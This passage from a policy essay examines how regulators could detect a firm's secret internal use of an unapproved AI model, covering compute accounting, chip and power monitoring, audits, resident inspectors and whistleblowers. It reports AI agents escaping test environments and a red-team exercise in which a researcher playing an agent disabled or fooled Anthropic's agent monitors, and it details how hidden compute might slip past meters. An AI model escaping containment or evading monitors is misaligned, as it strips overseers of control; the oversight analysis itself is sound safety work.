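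Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission had not opened them by December 6, when Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that officials were still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

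Whether it could do so depends on the research exemption. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews for *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts the interview, also quotes him as saying it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test environment as putting it into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions.

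Officials have given several answers. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. It told MLex (2026) that internal use, including the companies' testing, "might constitute market placement", and that it would judge each case separately. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could act once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

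These answers are hard to reconcile. If duties begin with pre-training, officials should be able to check a company's containment before anything escapes, but if the Act becomes enforceable only after an escape, they would have to wait for the harm that containment is supposed to prevent. The exemption does not cover real-world testing. That may help the Commission, but neither company meant its test to reach real targets. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging cases one by one was "not enough for legal certainty". He said Parliament should update the Act if the exemption does shield such tests.

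Northgate's engineers would have a weaker defense than OpenAI or Anthropic. The Act explicitly exempts testing, and an escaped test is an accident during testing, while writing billing software with N-2 is not testing. So even if the Commission lost over Hugging Face, Apollo Research's argument about working use might survive. But the incidents show that a regulator should not treat evaluation as harmless. Northgate's fourth condition allows unlimited evaluation of N-2 without requiring Northgate to contain the tests.

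### Objections to regulating internal use

Some people would prefer to exempt internal models from the rules, mainly to protect research. Developers try many versions of a model, and most never become products. If every experiment needed a filing, companies might run fewer of them, including safety tests. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly designed rule could discourage useful work, but reply that regulators could ask companies to extend the precautions they already use for products to internal systems of comparable power.

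Governments also already regulate dangerous work before anything goes on sale. Stix and colleagues found that rules for biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides commonly require risk assessments, information for officials and limits on who has access. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can copy and alter a model far more quickly than a laboratory can create a new pesticide. That makes prior approval of every version impractical, but it does not rule out limits on access. The proposals by Stix and colleagues cover only highly advanced systems with broad abilities, so most companies' internal software would be unaffected.

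Another objection is that a government office might leak its file on N-2, which would show competitors and foreign spies what Northgate's best model could do. Kwon and Casper agree that companies have legitimate secrets and that building secure facilities with qualified staff would be difficult, but they point out that bank, nuclear and drug regulators already handle confidential information. They also doubt that companies protect their own internal models well enough, because strong security is expensive and slows down work. Northgate's regulator could limit the risk by reading the most sensitive records on the company's premises.

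The objection about vague triggers is harder to answer. A company cannot obey a rule about "extensive" use if nobody knows what the word means, and officials could enforce it selectively. One of two alternatives Kwon and Casper discuss is to base the trigger on how the model is used, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive systems, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria are close to the risks that matter, but officials would depend on the company to describe its own use truthfully.

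The other is a numerical limit, such as a cap on the computation a company may spend running a model before it needs approval. Suppose Northgate could use 36,000 chip-hours to evaluate N-2, enough to run 50 chips for 30 days. The 500 chips its engineers use would exhaust that allowance in three days. A thorough safety test might need more than the allowance, so the regulator would have to be able to extend it. A small team could also do something dangerous with far less. But if officials could count the chip-hours, they would not have to decide whether each request was a test or ordinary work.

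## What traces would secret internal use leave?

Counting chip-hours is similar to how nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work out how much material a plant should have from what it started with, received and shipped, then measure what is there and ask the operator to explain any difference. Before 1991, they did this for the material Iraq had declared, and the figures matched. After the Gulf War, inspectors with wider powers discovered a large secret uranium enrichment program. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research center near Baghdad where the IAEA had been checking declared fuel for years.

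In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which countries can accept on top of ordinary inspections. A country that accepts it must describe its nuclear research, uranium mines and equipment factories. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and can wipe surfaces to look for microscopic traces of undeclared material.

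Even for declared material, accounting gets less sensitive as the quantities grow. A large plant can extract 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel. A 1 percent measurement error would be 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Northgate's inspectors would have both problems, because the firm could run N-2 on chips they didn't know about or hide a small job among 100,000 declared chips.

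### Compute accounting

Compute accounting applies the nuclear method to AI chips:

1. The regulator registers every advanced chip that Northgate owns or rents, and checks the list against the chip makers' sales records.
2. It estimates how much work those chips could have done in a month.
3. Northgate declares every job it ran, and inspectors re-run a random sample to confirm how much computation the jobs took.
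4. The inspectors subtract the declared work from the estimate and ask Northgate to explain the remainder.

The framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* builds on the IAEA's and addresses both parts of the problem Iraq posed. Under it, inspectors check that declared work follows the rules and look for undeclared work in both known and hidden data centers.

Suppose Northgate secretly lets all 2,000 engineers use N-2, and each of them gets 10 million output tokens a day from AI agents that write and test code around the clock. Together they use 20 billion tokens a day. If one chip produces 500 tokens a second, or 43.2 million a day, Northgate needs about 460 chips, which is under half a percent of its fleet. The accounts for a 30-day month might look like this:

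| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity of 100,000 chips | 72,000,000 |
| Serving N-1 to customers | 43,200,000 |
| Declared training and research | 22,000,000 |
| Declared evaluation of N-2 | 36,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 6,430,000 |
| Remainder | 334,000 |

The remainder is almost exactly the number of chip-hours the secret use would take. But inspectors could attribute it to secret use only if every other figure in the table were exact. A 1 percent error in the estimate for serving customers would be 432,000 chip-hours, more than the whole remainder. Northgate could also describe the hidden hours as idle time.

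The speed of 500 tokens a second is an assumption, and real speeds depend heavily on the model and the chip. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that it produced 168 billion output tokens in a day on an average of about 1,800 chips. That averages roughly 1,070 tokens a second per chip, counting the chips that were reading prompts. At that speed, Northgate would need only about 220 chips. If N-2 were much larger and produced only 100 tokens a second per chip, Northgate would need about 2,300, and a 4 percent error in the customer line would still be enough to hide them.

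Inspectors also have to estimate how efficiently an honest firm uses its chips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, training commonly reaches about half of a chip's theoretical speed. If inspectors overestimate Northgate's efficiency, they will accuse it of hiding work that never happened, and if they underestimate it, they leave room for hidden work. The report therefore covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and acknowledges that smaller uses could go undetected within the sensors' margins of error.

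A large training run is a different matter. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out a simple formula for a customer's total computation:

computation = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

If Northgate trained a model on half its fleet for three months, with each chip averaging 40 percent of its peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second, the run would take about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold in the main American bills. It would use 36 million chip-hours a month, over 100 times as many as the engineers' secret use. No plausible error could hide it, and if Northgate listed it as customer traffic, its invoices would fall far short of the use it reported.

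### What the chips could record

The idea of enforcing AI rules by monitoring chips owes much to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to police large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and the intermediate weights. Inspectors would then choose chips at random and check that the training described in one of the transcripts would have produced the saved weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up an unrecorded stock.

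Inspecting randomly chosen chips catches large jobs much more easily than small ones. If half of Northgate's chips had taken part in a secret training run, inspecting five of them would give a 97 percent chance of finding at least one that had. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 460 chips running N-2, inspectors would need to examine about 650. That is far more work but feasible, and it avoids the problem of measurement error, because a snapshot of N-2 on a chip that Northgate had declared as serving N-1 would be suspicious however little computation the chip had done. Inspectors could also demand an explanation for any snapshot that matched no declared model, in case Northgate had altered N-2 slightly.

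However, Shavit designed the system for training and did not intend it to cover small jobs. Shavit concedes that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and that once someone has trained a model in breach of the rules, others can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. N-2 is probably too big for a gaming computer, but a small cluster outside the registry could run it.

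Chips could also keep a running total of their work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters that count clock cycles or something similar and sign the readings with a key unique to the chip. The readings would improve the estimates in the accounts, but would not show which model the chip was running. Ansari rates such meters as still needing research, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop them and that they would take another 4 years to become widespread.

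### Rented chips

Cloud providers, which rent out computers, already keep much of the information a regulator would want. Their billing systems record how many chips a customer used, of what type and for how long, and often record power use and network traffic. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) suggest that governments use these companies to keep records and to verify and enforce the rules. They think providers could likely tell whether a customer was training a large model or running one at scale. Ansari rates billing records as usable today but notes that they do not cover chips a firm owns.

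For Northgate, the records would mainly make it harder to hide secret use on rented chips. If advanced chips rented for $3 an hour, 460 of them would cost about $1 million a month, which is trivial for a firm with $40 billion in annual revenue. Northgate could split the order among several providers or place it through a subsidiary. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommends that providers share information with each other and report each customer's total computation to the U.S. Commerce Department or accredited auditors twice a year. Northgate's order would be easy to find in a report that named the firm, but a regulator looking only for very large customers would miss it.

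### Telling training from inference

A regulator may want to know what kind of work a chip is doing without reading the firm's data. Training differs physically from inference. At each training step, the chips run the model on some data, then work backwards through it to adjust the weights. The second part takes about twice as many operations as the first. When many chips train together, they also stop about once a second to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls regularly.

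*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that detects training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. The program recognized training with 98.2 percent accuracy over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training as other work and improving the program in response. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguises that the program had not seen before. The program also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the work that was not training. At that rate, about 1,800 of the 60,000 chips that serve Northgate's customers would be wrongly flagged.

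These readings pass through software that the chip's owner controls, so the method needs hardware that stops Northgate from altering them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided relying on that software by placing a sensor on the chip's power supply. They recorded 1,610 samples of activity, 680 of them disguised, and distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

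Putting a sensor on every chip would be expensive, so a regulator might prefer one power meter for a whole building. In April 2026 Ansari noted that no published study gave a false alarm rate for detecting training from power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported one that October. Its method looks for the rhythm that training produces in power use and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. With a 1 percent false alarm rate, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five-minute recordings when the operator did not disguise them. Of the eight disguises tested, only one worked well. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but the method still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs over a whole day. In small experiments, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computation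 to train the model equally well.

Those results come from simulated power data. Other machines with a similar pattern of power use would trigger false alarms, and large batteries between the chips and the meter could hide a training run. But the results support the view that a firm would struggle to conceal a very large training run from someone measuring its electricity use.

Inference is harder. In a live service, requests come and go all the time, so there is no steady rhythm to find. A meter could instead be used to estimate how much work the chips did in total, since every operation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work would still fit within the measured energy, as a share of the machine's capacity:

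hidden share = h × (r₁ − r₀)/r + E/(r × C)

Here h is the share of capacity that declared work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy that work might take per operation, and r is the least energy a hidden operation could take. E is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and C is the machine's capacity in operations. Suppose declared work uses 60 percent of capacity and takes between 1 and 1.2 units of energy per operation, a hidden operation takes at least 1 unit, and the overheads are known exactly. Northgate could do the declared work at 1 unit per operation, claim that it took 1.2, and use the difference for hidden work equal to 12 percent of capacity (0.6 × 0.2/1). The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

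Measurements on NVIDIA's A100, an older AI chip, gave a worst case of 116 percent. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster, less precise number format than declared work. Under the tightest restrictions, which included re-running the declared work at a known operating point, the worst case fell to 5.9 percent. If that figure held across Northgate's whole fleet, the meter could not rule out hidden work on 5,900 chips, about 13 times what the engineers need.

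### Looking for undeclared work of any kind

Northgate's fourth condition concerns inference by the wrong model, so a monitor would need to detect more than training. A more promising approach is to record what the declared work looks like and investigate anything that differs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this with a current sensor on a single NVIDIA H200 chip. The program learned only from recordings of permitted activity (reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle). It then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained hidden training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds.

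The weak point is the recordings of permitted work used to set the monitor's alarm level. If about 5 percent of them are of training, the monitor can miss some kinds of hidden training without raising any extra alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made and occasionally plant known violations. These would have to resemble permitted work closely, because a monitor set with such recordings still caught obvious training. Recordings from one day were also a poor guide to other days. In a rough check, a monitor based on one short session flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days.

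The better monitor, trained on several days of data, raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in Northgate's fleet produced false alarms that often, inspectors would have about 270,000 a day to investigate. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation. This approach works only if there are few enough alarms for inspectors to follow up.

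This method may also be unable to distinguish N-2 from N-1. The experiment tried to detect training, using one small model with 168 million weights. If Northgate made N-2 by training N-1 a little further, the two would have the same size and structure and would probably draw almost the same current. A model with a different design might stand out, but nobody has shown that it would.

Network monitors could reveal more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes devices that intercept the data sent between chips and check it against the declared work. By reading the data itself, these devices might confirm that a model had stayed in one place, even when only a few chips used it. But the software to analyze so much traffic does not exist yet, and the most thorough monitors would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Measuring only the amount of traffic would help less. *Mechanisms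 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that training and inference both spread work across the chips in a server, so heavy traffic there may not distinguish them.

### Would catching training catch secret use?

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador is somewhat reassured that an unapproved model must be trained before it can be used, and rates undeclared training as a "shallow" problem. One reason was that few data centers could handle the training, and the largest already had to report their location and capacity to the federal government. That requirement came from an executive order covering clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

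Later research still supports much of Salvador's confidence. If Northgate secretly trained an entirely new model on 50,000 chips, the compute accounts, a power meter or a handful of chip inspections could each expose it. Even without a reporting law, 50,000 chips are hard to hide from suppliers and neighbors.

That confidence does not extend to N-2. Northgate trained it openly, so the engineers need only a copy of the file to use it secretly, as in Salvador's example. Northgate could also buy, steal or download a model that someone else trained.

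A modest update would be nearly as hard to detect. If N-1 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, Northgate could improve it with another 1 percent of that, which would occupy about 500 chips for three months. In the accounts, this run would look only slightly larger than the engineers' secret use. Power and current sensors might still identify it as training, but Northgate could hide it among its 22 million chip-hours a month of permitted research. Training detection therefore works well for enforcing rules about creating large new models, but poorly for rules about how firms use models they already have. Ansari finds the same bias in the law, where the main computing thresholds all apply to training and none cover inference.

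### Access logs, code and output

Inspectors can also look for secret use in the records of employees' work. Northgate presumably has software that lets employees send requests to its internal models, and that software could log which account used which model and how many tokens the account received. The engineers' 20 billion tokens a day are a tiny part of what the whole fleet could produce, but the 50 chips that Northgate uses to evaluate N-2 could produce only about 2.2 billion. An accurate log of N-2's use would therefore expose the breach at once, even if it didn't record what anyone had asked. But Northgate keeps the log and could let its engineers reach N-2 by a route that isn't logged.

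The code is harder to disguise. Software companies keep a history of every change to their programs, with its author and date, and some coding assistants label their own contributions. A regulator with copies of both models could calculate how probable each new piece of code was under N-2 and under N-1, as it could for answers from Northgate's API. This would be weaker evidence than a test of API answers, because engineers edit the code and inspectors may not know the instructions that produced it. But if the code were consistently more probable under N-2 across thousands of changes, that would be hard to explain unless engineers had used N-2. Some of the code would also be in products that Northgate had already sent to customers and could no longer alter.

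A sudden rise in output is much weaker evidence of secret use. If Northgate's engineers made twice as many changes in the month after N-2 finished training, they might have been using N-2, but the company might also have hired people, improved its approved tools or counted changes differently. Inspectors could use such a jump to decide which teams to question first.

| Trace | Who controls the record | What it could show | Main weakness |
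|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and cloud bills | Suppliers | Chips that Northgate did not declare | Do not show which model ran |
| Power meter | The regulator or the electricity company | Large training runs | Cannot pick out a few hundred chips doing inference |
| Weight snapshots | Northgate, unless the hardware stops it altering them | N-2 on chips declared for other work | Need new security features on chips |
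| Access logs | Northgate | Who used N-2, and how much | Northgate can leave requests out |
| Code history | Northgate, apart from code already in customers' hands | Text that N-2 probably wrote | Engineers edit it, and may lawfully use N-1 |
| Published results | Northgate decides what to publish | That a more capable model exists | A firm hiding its use of the model can stay silent |

Records that Northgate controls are most useful when inspectors can compare them with evidence it doesn't control. For example, a cloud provider's bill might list chips that appear nowhere in the access logs, or a customer might have software that N-2 very probably wrote when, according to the logs, only testers were using the model.

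### Published results from unreleased models

Companies sometimes reveal their internal models. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day over an error. Anyone could conclude from the manuscripts that OpenAI had a model with unusual mathematical ability and had already used it for valuable work outside a test.

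OpenAI broke no approval condition by doing this, because none applied to it. Under Northgate's fourth condition, the same project would be borderline. Giving N-2 thousands of unsolved problems is a reasonable way to measure its ability, but publishing the answers as contributions to mathematics also uses its work.

The project also shows that valuable work may need little computation. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. If each problem had taken 10 million output tokens, 460 chips at Northgate's assumed speed could have produced all the answers in two days, a run that compute accounting would have missed.

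A firm breaking its approval conditions would not want the attention that OpenAI wanted. Northgate could use N-2's results in its products without publishing them, or publish them under the names of its own mathematicians, who would know they had not done the work.

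## What can inspectors, auditors and employees find that remote tests cannot?

Northgate's engineers know which model answers their requests, but tests run from outside the firm cannot reveal this. To find out, a regulator needs inspectors or auditors inside the firm, or employees who come forward. How much inspectors learn depends on what the firm has to show them.

### Three levels of access

Inspectors with the least access see only a model's answers, as customers do. Those with more access can also examine the model's weights and its internal calculations as it runs. The broadest access extends to the firm itself, including its documents, logs, code and staff.

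| Access | Swapped model | Missing safeguard | Secret internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Often detectable, unless Northgate swaps the model only for chosen customers | Detectable if the safeguard changes the answers | Invisible |
| Weights and internals | Inspectors can identify the filed model, but must still link it to the live service | Inspectors can test the filter and the model separately | Inspectors learn what N-2 can do, not who uses it |
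| Documents, logs and staff | Routing records and server settings can reveal exemptions | Settings logs, alert records and rosters show what really runs | Access logs, code and interviews can show who used N-2 and why |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument that auditors need more than a model's answers. At the time, outside auditors of the leading private models had worked almost entirely from answers. Google had told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, a claim Casper's team calls unsubstantiated.

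The paper gives several reasons why auditors need more than remote access. A model accepts far too many possible inputs to test them all, so remote testers find mostly the failures they already suspect. They also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors with the model's weights can calculate which inputs are most likely to make it fail, and can train it a little further to check for dormant dangerous abilities.

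Casper and colleagues focused mainly on finding dangerous flaws. Enforcing approval conditions depends less on the weights and more on the firm's records. Inspectors with a perfect copy of N-2 could measure everything it can do without learning whether the billing team had used it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit because it gives direct evidence about the particular system. The paper goes too far when it suggests that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice, since a firm can recognize test traffic and treat it differently. But inspectors still need to send requests to the live system, however much else they see, because the model they study at headquarters may not be the one customers get.

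### Grades of assurance

An audit report is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how much the auditors could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) so that readers would know how far to trust a conclusion.

| Level | What auditors get | What they could catch | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months of API access, some private documents | Glaring gaps between policy and documentation | $300,000 to $600,000 |
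| AAL-2 | Months of access to some internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of test results | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years of access to all models, relevant messages and decisions | Most concealment, and large undeclared training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous monitoring, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden inference jobs | Several million dollars a year |

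Under this scheme, an AAL-2 audit should detect an ordinary model swap, because auditors check that the model they examined is the one in service. It would also have a fair chance of finding a neglected filter. But the auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and they could miss an undeclared system. The engineers' use of N-2 would occupy only about 460 chips, so only an AAL-4 audit is meant to catch it reliably from the computing records. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-4 infeasible and guessed that it might be ready in late 2027 if investment began soon.

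The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even $10 million a year would be 0.025 percent of Northgate's revenue. A shortage of qualified auditors will probably be a bigger constraint than money. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that conduct or promote audits of AI companies, so they have a stake in the demand for them.

Two of the paper's suggestions would help a regulator at any level. Auditors should draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. They should also list the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding should lapse when those conditions change. A clean report on Northgate's filter would expire when the firm rebuilt it.

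### Inspectors who never leave

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two to a site. They have offices there, tour the plant, attend meetings, read maintenance records and watch staff carry out tests. Kwon and Casper note that the inspectors can see monitoring data in real time.

Once these inspectors have met the requirements for entry, NRC rules let them move around the plant as freely as regular employees. The operator's staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived. The agency limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, generally to seven years, to keep inspectors from growing too close to the people they inspect.

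Inspectors based at a site can still miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure. Signs such as rust and acid deposits had been accumulating for years. The NRC had inspectors based at the plant, but its own review later found that the agency had failed to put together information it already had.

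A resident inspector with an employee's account could search Northgate's code and messages from a desk, which would make an AI firm easier to inspect in some ways. But Northgate would control what that account could see, and the inspector could not discover a hidden directory by walking around the site. The regulator would need its own technical staff to check the account's permissions against Northgate's full list of systems.

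### A resident inspector's week at Northgate

Evaluating N-2 and working with it use the same computation, which is the weak point of the fourth condition, so inspectors at Northgate could begin there. They could pick 20 jobs from the evaluation log and trace each output to its destination. A genuine test should have a plan, a score and a named evaluator. If one of the outputs had ended up in the billing software, the inspectors would have found the breach.

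They would also interview engineers privately, choosing the names themselves. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 engineers use N-2 for ordinary work. Twenty random interviews would almost certainly include at least one of them, but that person might lie. If only one user in ten gave the game away, each interview would have a 2.5 percent chance of exposing the breach, and inspectors would need 119 for a 95 percent chance. At half an hour each, that is about 60 hours of work. Questions about ordinary events would probably work better than a direct accusation:

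- Which assistant did you use for your last five code changes, and can you open it now?
- What happened to the code that N-2 wrote during its last evaluation?
- Who can exempt a customer from the biological weapons filter, and when did someone last do so?
- Which alert did your team last receive, and what did you do about it?

The inspectors would then check what they were told against the records. For example, an engineer's account of a filter exemption should agree with the settings log, the customer's contract and the date of the code change. They could also do spot checks, such as picking a server and asking for a hash of its loaded model computed with a new key, or visiting the monitoring room at 3 a.m. to count the staff. They could compare the results with the compute accounts, which show a discrepancy but not what the compute was used for.

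None of this would help much if Northgate ran N-2 through a subsidiary whose staff were not on the interview list. Inspectors would also need the right to question contractors and affiliated companies.

### METR inside the AI companies

No AI company has resident government inspectors of this kind, but several have voluntarily let in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The terms of access have varied widely.

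| Arrangement in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could withhold from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | The most capable internal models with their written reasoning, and information on internal use, monitoring and progress | Any non-public information about itself |
| Study of research speed at Anthropic, August to October | Test scores of unreleased models, computing data, surveys, documents and interviews | Any non-public information |
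| Team based at Anthropic, announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, with some exclusions | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance |

The pilot, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), studied whether AI agents inside the four companies could start operating without permission. METR asked each company about its models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. It wrote a private report for each company, which then approved which non-public details could appear in the public report. No company could veto the public report, and each got a courtesy draft a week before publication.

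Any company could also leave unannounced until it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that its need for good working relationships affected these choices, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

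Inside access revealed things that no customer could have found. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehavior. Playing the part of an agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught quickly if the company had also monitored the researcher's notes. An inspector who only checked that the monitors were switched on would have missed this weakness.

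### Who controls the findings

METR's study of research speed went deeper into a single company, Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes spending on AI agents over time, the amount of code written, surveys of how much AI helped each team, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Northgate's inspectors would want almost exactly these records to look for secret use of N-2. But Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and withheld information in a few cases.

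After METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that it had relied on evidence missing from the published version, and list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. The public learned that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but could not check most of the reasoning.

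Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument against publishing the details, but it gives Anthropic little reason to withhold them from a regulator that can keep them confidential.

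METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration," according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Northgate's published reports could mislead a regulator in the same way, even if every sentence in them were defensible.

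Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the newest arrangement, in which six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. METR can say so publicly if it thinks the company has cut too much from a report. The team cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or the design of the models. Excluding customer data would seriously handicap inspectors at Northgate, who need the traffic logs to look for filter exemptions and swapped answers. To protect that data, they could run their checks on Northgate's computers and take away only the results.

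Anthropic compares its visitors to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot end the arrangement because it dislikes their findings.

### Paying the inspectors and keeping secrets

Inspectors can come to see things the firm's way, a problem known as capture, and payment is the obvious cause. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded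 evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says companies have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for research. This suggests that an evaluator can depend on a company for access as well as for money. A legal right of entry would remove the dependence for access.

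Nuclear regulation also offers a way to pay for inspections. Plant operators cover most of the NRC's budget through compulsory fees, but the agency hires the inspectors and decides where they work. Northgate could likewise pay a levy to its regulator. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would be under more pressure to please the developer, because it chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay auditors at AAL-3 and above.

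Protecting trade secrets makes inspection harder. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about unreleased models, which they discuss by codename. METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Casper and colleagues recommend secure rooms on the company's premises. They note that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, since AI companies often recruit each other's researchers.

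Moving resident inspectors every few years guards against capture by keeping friendships from forming, but it can increase the risk of leaks. An inspector whose next posting was at Northgate's main competitor would arrive knowing how N-2 works. A regulator could give inspectors other duties for a year or two between postings, though it would then need more inspectors.

### Employees who come forward

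Whistleblowers can save inspectors much of the search. Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in any month, independently of the others. If five people know that Northgate has exempted a customer from the filter, the chance of at least one report that month is about 2.5 percent. If 500 engineers secretly use N-2, it is about 92 percent. The second figure may be far too high, because engineers who see everyone else keeping quiet may well do the same.

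Volkswagen's staff kept its emissions-cheating software secret for years. In August 2015 an employee told California regulators, against supervisors' instructions, that the cars treated emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road, according to facts the company admitted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017. As the company prepared to admit the cheating, about 40 employees destroyed thousands of documents. The disclosure to regulators helped end the deception, but it came only after outside measurements had made the company's explanations hard to sustain.

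California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. AI developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, or use contracts to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer on Northgate's billing team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of other laws to the government. Neither law clearly protects an independent contractor.

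Kwon and Casper note that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. The state's general labor law provides some protection, including for some independent contractors.

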